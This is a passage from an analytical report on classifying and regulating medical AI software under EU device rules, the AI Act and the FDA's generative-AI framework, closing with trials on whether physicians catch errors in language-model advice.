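The main objection to this approach is that severity is only part of risk, so a test based on severity alone can put programs with very different risks in the same class. Suppose two programs each make 1,000 errors in 100,000 uses, and any error could kill the patient if a doctor acted on it. If doctors catch 95% of the first program's errors and 10% of the second's, they miss 50 dangerous errors from the first and 900 from the second.

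This objection applies less to the matrix than to the wording of the current Rule 11, because the matrix's columns give some credit for human judgement. A doctor who receives a set of options that require no immediate action has more opportunity to think than one who receives a diagnosis in an emergency. But the columns describe how the maker expects people to use the output, not how often they catch mistakes, and a busy doctor may follow a suggestion as readily as an instruction.

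COCIR would make human oversight part of the classification rule. Under its main proposal, software for non-serious conditions would always be in class I. Software used with a health professional's oversight would be in class IIa for both serious and critical conditions. Without that oversight, it would be in class IIb for serious conditions and class III for critical ones. COCIR argues that authorities can verify oversight in practice by checking whether a professional reviews the output before anyone acts on it, whether she can reject it, and whether the review is more than a formality.

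This is more concrete than the difference between informing and driving, but it has a similar weakness: a maker can write "for use under professional oversight" in its instructions as easily as "informs". The proposal also lowers the class for critical software by two steps, from III to IIa, based on a check that may not work.

COCIR says it took the idea of oversight partly from IMDRF's N81, but the two documents differ here. COCIR favours oversight because it reflects residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards. N81 recommends setting the category before counting safeguards. It also lists the presence of a professional among the features that describe a product, which gives COCIR some support. How far the two differ depends largely on whether the doctor is part of the product's intended use or a safeguard added to it, and N81 doesn't settle that.

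IMDRF also warns that having a trained user doesn't always reduce hazards. One of its examples is software that shows heart failure patients the trends from a wearable heart monitor. If doctors see the trends too, they may spot problems that patients would miss, but the software then has to be clear to two very different audiences.

It seems reasonable to base the initial requirements on how severe the harm from a wrong output could be, and to relax them if the maker shows in realistic tests that users catch the errors. Assuming from the start that users will catch them gives makers much less reason to test whether they do.

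### The stroke list under the harm test

Triage counts as driving clinical management, and a blocked brain artery is a critical condition, so the stroke list falls into category III of the matrix. A clear advantage of the matrix over the US test of independent review is that it covers missed strokes as well as flagged ones, because the category doesn't depend on whether the software presented a recommendation.

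The EU class is less certain. Under both the current guidance and the table above, the list would be in class IIb. But a longer wait can cause irreversible brain damage, so a literal reading of either the current Rule 11 or the redraft could put it in class III.

COCIR's proposal could put the reordered list of scans in class IIa or class III. A radiologist eventually reads every scan, and if that counts as professional oversight, the list would be in class IIa. But nobody approves the new order before it takes effect, so if oversight has to come before the harm, the list has none and belongs in class III.

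These tests also measure the seriousness of the disease more than the harm an error adds. If a program misses a stroke in a moderately busy clinic, the patient may wait only a few minutes longer. But a program that mistakes a bleed for a blockage could lead a doctor to give a clot-dissolving drug to a patient who is bleeding into the brain. The matrix puts the two programs only one category apart.

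## The view that only safety functions and dangerous failures count

Rule 11 puts nearly all medical software in a class that needs an outside assessor, even software for mild, slow conditions. The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI from 2024, also covers products such as lifts, toys and gas boilers, where most AI cannot hurt anyone. When AI is one part of a larger product, the Act's strict duties apply only if that part protects people or could endanger them by failing.

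### The case for leaving ordinary features out

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) leave most AI in thermostats, washing machines, refrigerators and televisions outside the strict duties because its failures do little harm. A washing machine that misjudges a load wastes some water, and if the AI in a connected toy picks the wrong song, a child hears a song she doesn't like.

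Making the toy company document its training data and keep logs would cost money and protect nobody. It would also take up the time of engineers and assessors, who are in short supply. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards on high-risk AI, and had published only one by October 2026. Experts who are busy with song recommendations have less time for the sensor that stops a robot arm when someone walks up to it. And if most safety files concern harmless features, people may treat all of them as a formality.

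The argument depends on someone, usually the maker, correctly separating the harmless features from the dangerous ones. Makers can get this badly wrong, as Boeing did with flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Even the Commission's list of harmless appliances has a footnote on possible exceptions, such as smart door locks and child locks, whose classification depends on their design and likely users.

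### By function or by failure

The Act calls AI systems with strict duties "high-risk". Their makers have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, write technical documentation, keep records, inform users and provide for human oversight. AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if it meets both of these conditions:

- The AI is a safety component of the product, or is itself the product.
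- The law on that kind of product requires an outside body to assess it before sale.

Some product laws let a maker skip assessment by an outside body if it follows official standards. In the Commission's view, doing so does not change the AI's high-risk status.

The AI Act now defines a safety component as a part that performs a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers "the health and safety of persons or property". This wording appears in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

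A part performs a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. For example, a camera system may detect a person near an industrial robot and stop the machine. A function can qualify even if it only gives advice. The European Commission counts AI that detects when a safety-related part has worn down, although a mechanic still has to replace it.

A part with no protective purpose qualifies if its failure is dangerous. The maker has less control over this test, which depends on the product's design and on what happens when the AI goes wrong. The Commission counts wrong outputs, lost function, declining performance and late outputs as failures. It interprets "endanger" as increasing a hazard. The danger must be more than theoretical, and purely financial loss, reputational harm and inconvenience do not count.

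The Commission's examples show how little a feature's selling point settles:

| AI system | Possible selling point | What a failure could do | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift door control | Efficient operation | Injure a passenger | Yes |
| Lane assistance in a car | A better driving experience | Steer the car into a collision | Yes |
| Targeted crop spraying | Less use of chemicals | Spray someone nearby | Yes |
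| Combustion control in a gas appliance | Energy savings | Cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion | Yes, if the design allows this |
| Heating schedule | Energy savings | Leave a room cold or raise the bill | No |
| Billing control | Efficient service | Produce a wrong bill | No |

The two heating systems have the same aim, but one controls a flame and the other only sets a timetable.

Lane assistance is the most relevant example for assistive functions because the driver is still at the wheel and can often correct the steering. The Commission still counts it, so the presence of a supervising person does not by itself exclude a feature. The Commission's draft also considers how much influence the AI has over the hazard, so a feature that only displays a suggestion might be treated differently.

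The Act treats assistance more leniently outside safety components. Its Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, such as sorting job applications and scoring credit. A system on that list can be exempt from the strict duties if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work for someone else's assessment and does not materially influence the outcome. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and the Act has no equivalent for safety components.

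### What the 2026 amendment changed

EU legislators revised these rules in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 8, 2026. They gave their reasons in its preamble, which *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces. They thought the old definition left makers unsure whether a part counted, and that it risked putting too many systems in the high-risk category. The amendment makes four relevant changes:

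- It ties a "safety function" to the maker's intended purpose. The legislators add that AI does not perform a safety function just because it is inside a regulated product.
- It excludes AI "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of user assistance, performance optimisation, efficient service, automation, convenience or quality control.
- It overrides that exclusion for AI whose failure or malfunction "would endanger health and safety". Such AI is a safety component after all.
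- It disregards outside assessments that a product needs only because of other kinds of risk, such as radio interference that doesn't affect anyone's health or safety.

The exclusion is narrower than it looks, because the override cancels nearly all of it. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency has no safety function, so it could only have counted because its failure was dangerous. Under the override, it still counts if its failure would endanger people.

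That leaves failures that endanger only property. Suppose software tunes a lift's motor to save energy, and a fault could burn out the motor without endangering passengers. Under the old definition, the software was arguably a safety component because its failure endangers property. Now the exclusion applies, and the override doesn't mention property.

Even this is uncertain, because the general definition still includes danger to property, and if a court read the override the same way, the exclusion would remove nothing. A maker might also argue that the word "would" in the new wording requires a more likely danger than the Commission's draft, which covers failures that "could" endanger people. The difference is probably small, because purely theoretical dangers already don't count under the draft.

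In practice, the exclusion mainly gives makers something to point to if an official suggests that every piece of AI in a lift must be a safety component. To rely on it, a maker must still work out what happens when the AI fails, as the old definition required. The exclusion also refers to what the AI is "used" for, while the legislators' explanation refers to what the maker intends. If building staff start using the motor software's temperature readings as a fire warning, the maker's original purpose may no longer be enough to keep the software excluded.

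### The guidelines are still a draft

The Commission published its draft on May 19, 2026, before the amendment became law, and the draft quotes the old definition. The Commission's help page *High-risk AI in regulated products* also quotes the old definition and repeats many of the examples. The examples in the table probably still hold, because the "yes" cases all involve danger to people.

No final version of the guidelines seems to exist yet, although the Act set a deadline of February 2, 2026. Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that the consultation on the draft ran until June 23 and that the guidelines will not be binding, since the EU's Court of Justice has the last word. Mayer Brown (2026) still described them as a draft on July 30, and Uuk's round-up of November 24 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) mentions no final text.

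The amendment has applied since July 27, 2026, but it also postponed the duties. Those for high-risk AI in regulated products start on August 2, 2028, a year later than first planned, and those for the uses in Annex III start on December 2, 2027. The legislators blamed late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. A model on sale when the duties start can stay on sale without meeting them until its maker significantly changes the design. This gives makers a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid significant design changes afterward.

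### The dispute over machinery

The Act divides product laws into two groups. For products under Section A, such as lifts and toys, the high-risk duties apply directly to makers. For products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, very little of the Act applies directly, and equivalent duties have to come through each sector's own rules. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

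Trade unions objected strongly. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) present the European Trade Union Confederation's case. They imagine a forklift whose AI emergency braking fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but afterwards no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. Ståhl and Romani point out that machinery law has no AI-specific equivalent of the AI Act's duties on matters such as data and quality management. They also argue that the move was unnecessary because the Act already had ways to prevent duplicate work.

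industriAll Europe's *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026), a letter on behalf of seven million workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, raised similar concerns with the member of the European Parliament Arba Kokalari during the negotiations. industriAll Europe also asked whether any evidence showed that the old arrangement was a disproportionate burden on manufacturers.

The legislators replied in the recitals that the two laws might overlap and that machinery needs an approach suited to the sector. They require the Commission to write the AI Act's relevant requirements into machinery law, at a consistent level of protection, by August 2, 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may use the AI Act's standards. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that the general safety requirements for machinery still apply in the meantime.

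Ståhl and Romani describe the period until 2028 as a limbo for workers. It results mainly from the legislators' decision to postpone the duties for all regulated products to the same date, not from the move to Section B. A forklift maker would not have had to meet the duties sooner under Section A. The unions have a better argument about what the new rules will contain. Nobody could say in August 2026 how fully the Commission would carry the duties over, and standards can't create a protection that the law leaves out. The recitals also give no figures for the burden meant to justify the change.

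Unions are also worried about the definition. Ståhl and Romani warn that narrowing "safety component" any further could put AI-supported braking outside the high-risk category. The current text does not exclude it, because the forklift's braking system is meant to prevent collisions and so has a safety function. But the definition still matters for machinery after the move, because the new machinery rules are only required to cover AI that the Act classes as high-risk.

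### Medical devices stay in, for now

Medical devices remain in Section A, so the Act's duties will apply to them directly from August 2028. The definition of a safety component matters less for them than for lifts, because AI software sold on its own as a medical device is itself the product. It is high-risk whenever device law requires a notified body to assess it, whether or not its failure would be dangerous.

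Under the current Rule 11, that includes almost all medical AI software. The prediabetes program would be high-risk if it used AI, even though its mistakes rarely do much harm. If the EU moved such software to class I, the software would also leave the AI Act's high-risk category. The narrow approach therefore has little effect on stand-alone medical software and matters mostly for AI inside larger devices. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a safety component.

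Makers of medical devices complain about having to satisfy both device law and the AI Act. The legislators answered that the AI Act deals with problems specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks on the model, and that makers can add the extra work to the risk and quality systems they already run. The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit particular duties where device law gives equal or better protection, provided the overall level of protection doesn't fall. The Commission has until August 2, 2027 to specify these cases, so makers don't yet know how much relief they will get.

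The Commission's pending proposal to revise the device rules would go further and move medical devices to Section B too.

### Does reordering a queue endanger anyone?

The stroke list is a medical device in its own right, and a notified body must assess it whether it falls in class IIb or class III. It is therefore high-risk regardless of whether reordering a queue "endangers" patients. That question would matter if the maker of a larger imaging system built the sorting in as one component. Annex III also lists emergency patient triage, which might cover the stroke list separately.

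Such a maker could describe the component's purpose as keeping the worklist efficient, which is not a safety function. Advertising faster stroke treatment would come closer to claiming one. Even then, the definition requires a safety function for the product, and a stroke is not a hazard that the imaging system creates.

The test of dangerous failure fits better, since the Commission counts both missed cases and late outputs as failures. Whether a missed stroke increases a hazard depends on what the patient's wait is compared with. Mastrianni and colleagues modelled a moderately busy clinic, in which a patient whose stroke the software misses waits about 6 minutes longer than with no software, but about 101 minutes longer than if the software had flagged the scan. If the whole delay carried through to treatment, the odds of a better recovery would be roughly 3% lower for the 6-minute delay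 and about 43% lower for the 101-minute delay, judging by the earlier study of treatment times.

The Commission doesn't say which comparison to use, but it does say that AI can endanger someone by causing a product to "remain in an unsafe state". This suggests that failing to remove a danger can count. On that reading, the 101 minutes matter and the sorting component is a safety component.

Reordering the queue can endanger patients under either comparison. On a very busy list, the delay compared with no software grows to about half an hour, which is not minor for someone with a blocked brain artery. In a quiet hospital, where the delay is 6 minutes, a maker could reasonably argue that this is the sort of "minor service degradation" the Commission disregards, and that the patient was never entitled to a place at the front of the queue. A maker who considered only quiet hospitals might therefore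 conclude that reordering doesn't endanger patients.

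## The view that oversight should follow autonomy

The stroke-list software reorders scans without needing the radiologist's approval, and she reads them in the new order. In that respect it acts more independently than the program that ranks chemotherapy drugs, even though choosing a cancer drug seems much weightier than sorting a queue. On the view that oversight should follow autonomy, this independence should largely determine how closely people supervise the software. Supporters of this view place products on a scale of autonomy levels.

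### Taking people out one at a time

Suppose a program that calculates drug doses makes 1,000 dangerous errors in a million prescriptions. A pharmacist reviews every dose and catches half of the errors. A nurse catches 80% of the rest, so 100 wrong doses reach patients. If the hospital drops the pharmacist's review, 200 do. If it then connects the program directly to the infusion pumps, bypassing the nurse, all 1,000 do, even though the program is as accurate as before.

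Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, connects this reasoning to the two parts of risk in ISO 14971, probability and severity. As software becomes more autonomous, oversight falls and a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. Autonomy therefore stands in for probability, but a regulator has to consider severity separately.

The view also has a practical advantage, because a regulator can usually tell from a product's design whether anyone has to approve an action before it happens. It takes an experiment to find out whether a professional really examines a recommendation.

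In IMDRF's 2014 matrix, the dosing program stays in the same category when a pump replaces the nurse, because the "treat or diagnose" column covers both cases. The American Medical Association (AMA) raised a similar complaint in a letter to the FDA. According to AMA's *FDA must guard against bias in AI, focus on patient outcomes*, the matrix leaves out whether people can intervene in a fully autonomous system.

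The complaint has become more pressing as such systems reach patients. In STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, a group of clinical safety researchers argue that medicine is unprepared for autonomous AI tools and chatbots.

The weak point in the dosing example is the assumption that the pharmacist and the nurse each catch a good share of the errors. If both assume the program is right, removing them does patients little harm. Autonomy levels are based on how many people could stop an error and don't measure how many errors those people actually stop.

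### Three scales

The AMA wrote its own scale for the codes that American doctors use to bill. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has three levels for AI in aviation, each with two parts.

| Level | What the machine does | Who has to notice a failure |
|---|---|---|
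| AMA assistive | Detects relevant data without analysing it | The doctor, who interprets the data and reports on it |
| AMA augmentative | Analyses or measures the data | The doctor, who still interprets and reports |
| AMA autonomous | Interprets the data and reaches a conclusion | Whoever can still contest the conclusion |
| SAE 0 | Warns the driver or intervenes for a moment | The driver |
| SAE 1 and 2 | Steers or controls speed (1), or does both (2) | The driver, who watches the road throughout |
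| SAE 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Mainly the system, which asks the driver to take over |
| SAE 4 and 5 | Drives and reaches a safe stop unaided, in certain conditions (4) or everywhere (5) | The system |
| EASA 1A and 1B | Helps the user take in information (1A) or choose what to do (1B) | The user, before acting |
| EASA 2A and 2B | Carries out tasks under a fixed division of labour (2A) or a flexible one (2B) | The user, who monitors the system and can override it |
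| EASA 3A | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | The system, which has to alert the person |
| EASA 3B | Decides and acts, and nobody can override it | Nobody on the spot |

The AMA uses "assistive" much more narrowly than this reference does. A program that suggests a diagnosis for a doctor to consider is an assistive function here, but the AMA would call it at least augmentative.

From the AMA's first category to its second, the software does more of the analysis, but the doctor's job stays the same. The big change comes with the third category, "autonomous", which the AMA divides into three levels. At the lowest, the software offers a conclusion and a doctor must act to carry it out. In the middle, the software starts the process but gives the doctor an alert or a chance to override it. At the highest, treatment goes ahead unless a doctor contests it, so a distracted doctor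 who does nothing allows treatment that would not have gone ahead at the lowest level.

On the driving scale, the important step is from level 2 to level 3. A level 2 car may steer and brake for an hour without help, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At level 3 the driver can look away, so the car has to detect that it is approaching a situation it can't handle early enough for her to take over. At level 4 she no longer has to be available. The step from level 4 to level 5 changes only where the car can drive.

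EASA's scale mostly measures how much authority the user has. The user keeps full authority up to level 2A, shares some of it at 2B, and has very little at 3A, where the user intervenes only after an alert.

SAE calls its levels descriptive, and they rank danger poorly. A level 4 shuttle that crosses a campus at walking pace is probably less dangerous than a level 2 car on a motorway. Automatic emergency braking is at level 0 because it acts only for a moment, even though it brakes without human approval. The emergency braking on the trade unions' imagined forklift would be classed in much the same way, though a worker's life could depend on it.

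### The FDA's grid

The FDA's August 18, 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, combines autonomy with severity. Generative AI produces text, images or other content and can respond to open-ended requests. At a November 2025 meeting on digital mental health, the agency had already stressed the difference between systems that a provider supervises and devices that diagnose or treat patients without a clinician, Mondaq reported.

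The grid's horizontal axis shows what the software does and its vertical axis shows the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions along the horizontal axis:

- **Non-directive information**, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack or similar event.
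- **Action-directing information**, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- **Action under a health professional's supervision.**
- **Fully autonomous action.**

"Action" includes assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug and starting an order set (a bundle of instructions for a patient's tests and treatment). Risk rises from the lower left of the grid to the upper right.

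Several of the FDA's examples involve roughly the same activity but differ in what happens if the software is wrong. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives the fullest list.

| Activity | Lower consequence | Higher consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Informing or advising | Hydrocortisone cream for a poison ivy rash | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain; how to adjust long-acting insulin |
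| Acting | Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat | Starting an order set for clot-dissolving treatment of a stroke |

In both cases the software only gives information, but someone who puts the wrong cream on a rash will probably itch for longer, while someone who stays at home with a heart attack may die.

Products are harder to compare when one is more autonomous but the other could do more harm. Advice about chest pain is less independent than an automatic antibiotic prescription, but a mistake in it could be far worse. IMDRF's matrix settles such cases by weighting severity and role equally. The FDA's grid doesn't specify how to weigh one axis against the other, so two reviewers could agree on where both products sit and still disagree about which one needs more scrutiny.

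The FDA's discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy, and the FDA doesn't say whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper doesn't help developers determine whether a function is a device. The FDA also doesn't connect the grid to device classes I, II and III or say how much scrutiny each region would bring, though it suggests that testing and monitoring could increase with risk.

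Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later.

### "Talk to your doctor"

Makers will most want to keep their products on the informing side of the line between informing and directing, but the FDA regards the two as ends of a continuum. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, more personal or more focused on an action, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". For example, a chatbot might tell a user, "Your potassium is 6.8, and hospitals usually treat people with that level the same day." The sentence contains no instruction, but most people would understand that they should go to a hospital that day.

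The FDA also notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make such an output less directive. This makes sense on the autonomy view, because the disclaimer puts a doctor between the software and the harm only if the patient reaches the doctor before acting. If a chatbot tells a man that his chest pain is probably indigestion and that he should talk to his doctor, he may well take an antacid and book an appointment for several days later.

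The FDA also counts it as an error when software sends people to hospital unnecessarily, so a maker can't avoid errors by having its software send everyone. Suppose 1,000 people ask about chest pain and 50 of them need emergency care. Software that sends all 1,000 misses nobody, but 950 people go unnecessarily. The harms that concern the agency include unnecessary care, strain on resources and anxiety. People may also lose trust in the software over time, which could be dangerous for someone who does need to go.

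The FDA is considering a higher position for software that patients use themselves. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that patients may not know enough to recognise a wrong output. The same reasoning applies to software that takes measurements or processes signals, because even a specialist often can't tell from a number that the measurement behind it was wrong.

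This is a sensible concern, but the FDA seems to put it on the wrong axis. The FDA would move such products up the consequences axis. A patient's inability to spot an overdose makes it more likely that nobody stops it, which the other axis is supposed to capture, but doesn't make the overdose any worse. This in effect brings the independent-review test back as part of severity. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA notes that considering a user's clinical knowledge appears consistent with the independent-review criterion for decision support. The law firm adds that the two frameworks don't match precisely.

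Two kinds of generative software, conversational and "agentic", are especially hard to classify. A conversation can begin with general information and drift towards instructions. Agentic systems plan and carry out several steps, sometimes using other software, so people have fewer chances to review what they do. The FDA asks whether agentic systems need extra oversight. Some of their uses, such as coordinating care or writing clinical notes, may fall outside device law.

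### The dispute over placement

The FDA had received more than 500 comments with a wide variety of recommendations by the time comments closed on October 19, 2026, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and AI developers, likes the idea of two axes. Its main criticism is that the paper gives makers and FDA reviewers no consistent way to place a product on either axis. It accepts that "talk to your doctor" doesn't make advice less directive, but says makers need to know what does. Otherwise, two companies could describe similar products differently, and reviewers would have no common standard for judging between them. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples from different areas of medicine.

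One reply is that the FDA does give some indicators of directiveness, namely how specific, personal and action-oriented the output is. Precise criteria would also be easy to game. If the test were whether the software uses the word "should", companies would avoid the word. Still, three adjectives give a company little help in deciding what evidence to collect, and the Chamber is right to want more.

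The Chamber also worries about sharp boundaries, where a small difference in how someone describes a product leads to a very different burden. Makers would then design around the boundary instead of the risk. This concern conflicts slightly with the Chamber's request for objective criteria, because clear criteria tend to create sharp boundaries. Worked examples are probably the best solution, because a maker can argue that its product falls between two of them, and the FDA can ask for an intermediate amount of evidence.

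The Chamber objects to treating software as riskier because a patient uses it. A tool that collects points to discuss at a future appointment is very different from one that recommends changing a dose now. This seems correct and doesn't really conflict with the FDA's reason for concern, which is strongest when the patient acts alone. The Chamber also wants the consequences axis to reflect the whole route from output to clinical action, including any human reviewer. That would mix severity with oversight even more than the FDA's version does.

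### An eye test without an eye doctor

A deeper objection is that a system's autonomy does not always match the danger it poses. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR to screen for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. It was the first device the FDA allowed to give a screening result without a clinician also interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either referring the patient to an eye specialist or screening again in 12 months.

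The maker tested it on 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites, and the researchers could fully analyse the results of 819. The system detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%). It missed 25 people who needed a specialist and referred 65 who didn't.

A specialist would soon discover the 65 mistaken referrals. The 25 missed patients would go unexamined until their next screening unless they noticed symptoms. The disease usually progresses slowly enough for that screening to catch it in time, but a patient whose disease is already advanced could lose sight before then.

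The system is about as independent as a diagnostic product can be, yet the FDA put it in class II, the same class as the stroke software. The case also weakens the idea that removing a person always removes a check. When the FDA authorised the system, it said that about half of people with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year, so for those patients the software was not replacing a specialist's examination.

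The case also supports the Chamber's complaint that systems are hard to place on the axis. This one could be "fully autonomous", because the FDA counts assigning a diagnosis as an action. It could equally be "action-directing information", because its output is only an instruction to refer or rescreen the patient, which someone at the clinic still has to arrange. If the best-known autonomous device in medicine fits two positions, less famous ones will be at least as hard to place.

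### A chatbot around a fixed protocol

UpDoc, which the FDA cleared on December 23, 2025, is the opposite sort of product. A language model talks with the patient, a fixed protocol governs the dosing, and a clinician supervises. Innolitics describes this as conversation on the outside and "a deterministic protocol on the inside", meaning that the same inputs always lead to the same dose. (MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. That is hard to square with UpDoc's clearance, unless the product was not yet on sale.)

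The design gives the least authority to the least predictable part of the product, the language model, which can phrase a question badly but can't generate a dose. Placing UpDoc at a single point on the activity axis would hide this, because the conversation and the dosing are separate functions with different degrees of independence.

The fixed protocol protects patients only if it gets the right inputs. Suppose the drug is long-acting insulin and the software collects blood sugar readings through conversation. If a patient says "eighty" and the model records "one hundred and eighty", the protocol, correctly applied, may raise a dose that should have stayed the same or been lowered. The supervising clinician would see a high reading and a reasonable response to it. She could catch the error if she heard the conversation or if the reading looked odd beside the others, but not by checking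 the dose against the protocol.

On a simple autonomy scale, the eye test ranks above UpDoc because no clinician interprets its result. But too much insulin can kill within hours, while untreated retinopathy usually takes much longer to destroy sight. If the drug is insulin, ranking the two products by autonomy alone puts them in the wrong order.

Few supporters of the view would rely on autonomy alone, and the FDA's second axis is there to prevent that. EASA likewise considers both a system's AI level and how critical the system is. Neither of the FDA's axes measures how many different things a product can do, which also seems to matter in this comparison. The eye test has two possible answers, so a trial of ordinary patients can show fairly well how it behaves. The same is true of a fixed dosing protocol. A chatbot that accepts any question could be less autonomous than either and still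 be much harder to test.

### An alert or a new order

The FDA wrote its grid for generative AI, but the grid's logic applies to any software, including stroke detectors that don't use generative AI. It distinguishes ContaCT's phone alert from software that reorders the radiologist's list, even though the two could use the same algorithm and miss the same strokes. IMDRF's matrix would put both in category III as triage.

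The alert and the reordering differ on the activity axis. The alert is action-directing information, since a specialist decides whether to open the scan. Reordering the list is an action, though a small one. Calling it "supervised" would overstate the radiologist's role, because the radiologist sees the list only after the software has changed it.

Under the AMA's categories, the sorting software is augmentative at most, because the radiologist still interprets and reports on every scan. The categories are based on who reads the images, so they don't account for the harm here, which comes from when she reads them.

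When the software misses a patient's stroke, only the product that reorders the list moves other patients ahead of her. An autonomy scale that treats this second product more strictly therefore reflects a difference that matters to patients.

But suppose the alerts also go to the radiologist, and she opens each scan as soon as its alert arrives. She then reads the scans in the same order the sorting software would have used, and the patient with the missed stroke waits just as long. The alert product still has a lower autonomy level, because a person chose which scan to open each time.

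## Do people catch the errors they are asked to review?

Each of the four tests depends at some point on people noticing when software is wrong. The US exemption for decision support assumes that a professional can review the advice, and autonomy scales rate a product as less risky if someone has to approve its actions. To test how well doctors notice errors, researchers have run randomised trials in which some of the software's advice was wrong.

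The useful number is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer notices and corrects before anyone acts on them. If software produces N outputs a year, a share e of them is wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the wrong ones, then:

errors that pass = N × e × (1 − c)

Suppose a hospital's software produces 10,000 outputs a year and 200 of them (2%) are wrong. Reviewers who catch 90% of the errors miss 20, while reviewers who catch 40% miss 120. For the weaker reviewers to miss only 20, the maker would have to cut the error rate to about 0.33%.

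Reviewers can also overrule the software when it is right. If they overrule 1% of the 9,800 correct outputs, they add 98 errors, which raises the better reviewers' total from 20 to 118. A reviewer who rejected every output would catch every error but would also reject all 9,800 correct outputs.

### Following wrong advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. They first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer, with the passages it cited from guidelines and a textbook, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

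The physicians did much worse when the software was wrong, which the published counts imply happened in 92 of the 736 decisions. They had been right in 48 of those 92 on their own, but were right in only 31 after seeing the software's wrong answer. By that measure, they caught about a third of the errors.

The citations seem to have mattered a lot. In 48 decisions, the physician started out right and the software was wrong. In 25 of these, she judged that no cited passage supported the software's answer, and she kept her own answer 23 times. In the other 23 decisions, she thought at least one passage supported the software's answer, and she kept her own only 8 times. This is awkward for the independent-review test, because showing a doctor the sources is supposed to help her check the software. But the numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad citations at random,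 so the questions with convincing citations may have been harder.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi and colleagues gave 72 physicians with AI training six written cases and let them consult ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious mistakes in its advice on three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw a note on ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, which three other language models had helped to set. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning. Because the signal depends partly on other language models, it will help less when they make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

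The team's first trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), measured how much damage such mistakes do. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received flawed advice in three of six cases scored 73.3%, against 84.9% for those who received ChatGPT's unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The score covers all six cases, so the loss on the three flawed ones was presumably about twice as large. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the physicians in each group used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Sánchez's review of this literature, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), points out that the trial had no untrained physicians for comparison. Training wasn't enough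 to protect these doctors, but it may still have helped.

How software presents its advice also affects whether people catch its errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Some had no help, and the others saw a single diagnosis from GPT-4, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, or a list of five possible diagnoses. The errors were GPT-4's own. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it 25% to 31% of the time if it came alone, 30% if it came with reasoning, and 63% to 80% if it was at the top of a list.

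This result goes against the FDA's 2022 preference for a list of options over a single answer. The comparison is uneven, because the model's top-listed diagnosis was wrong in 7 of the 20 cases, while its diagnosis was wrong in only 4 when it gave its reasoning. Someone who overrides a wrong diagnosis may also fail to find the right one. Still, nothing in the result suggests that a list protects people from the model's errors.

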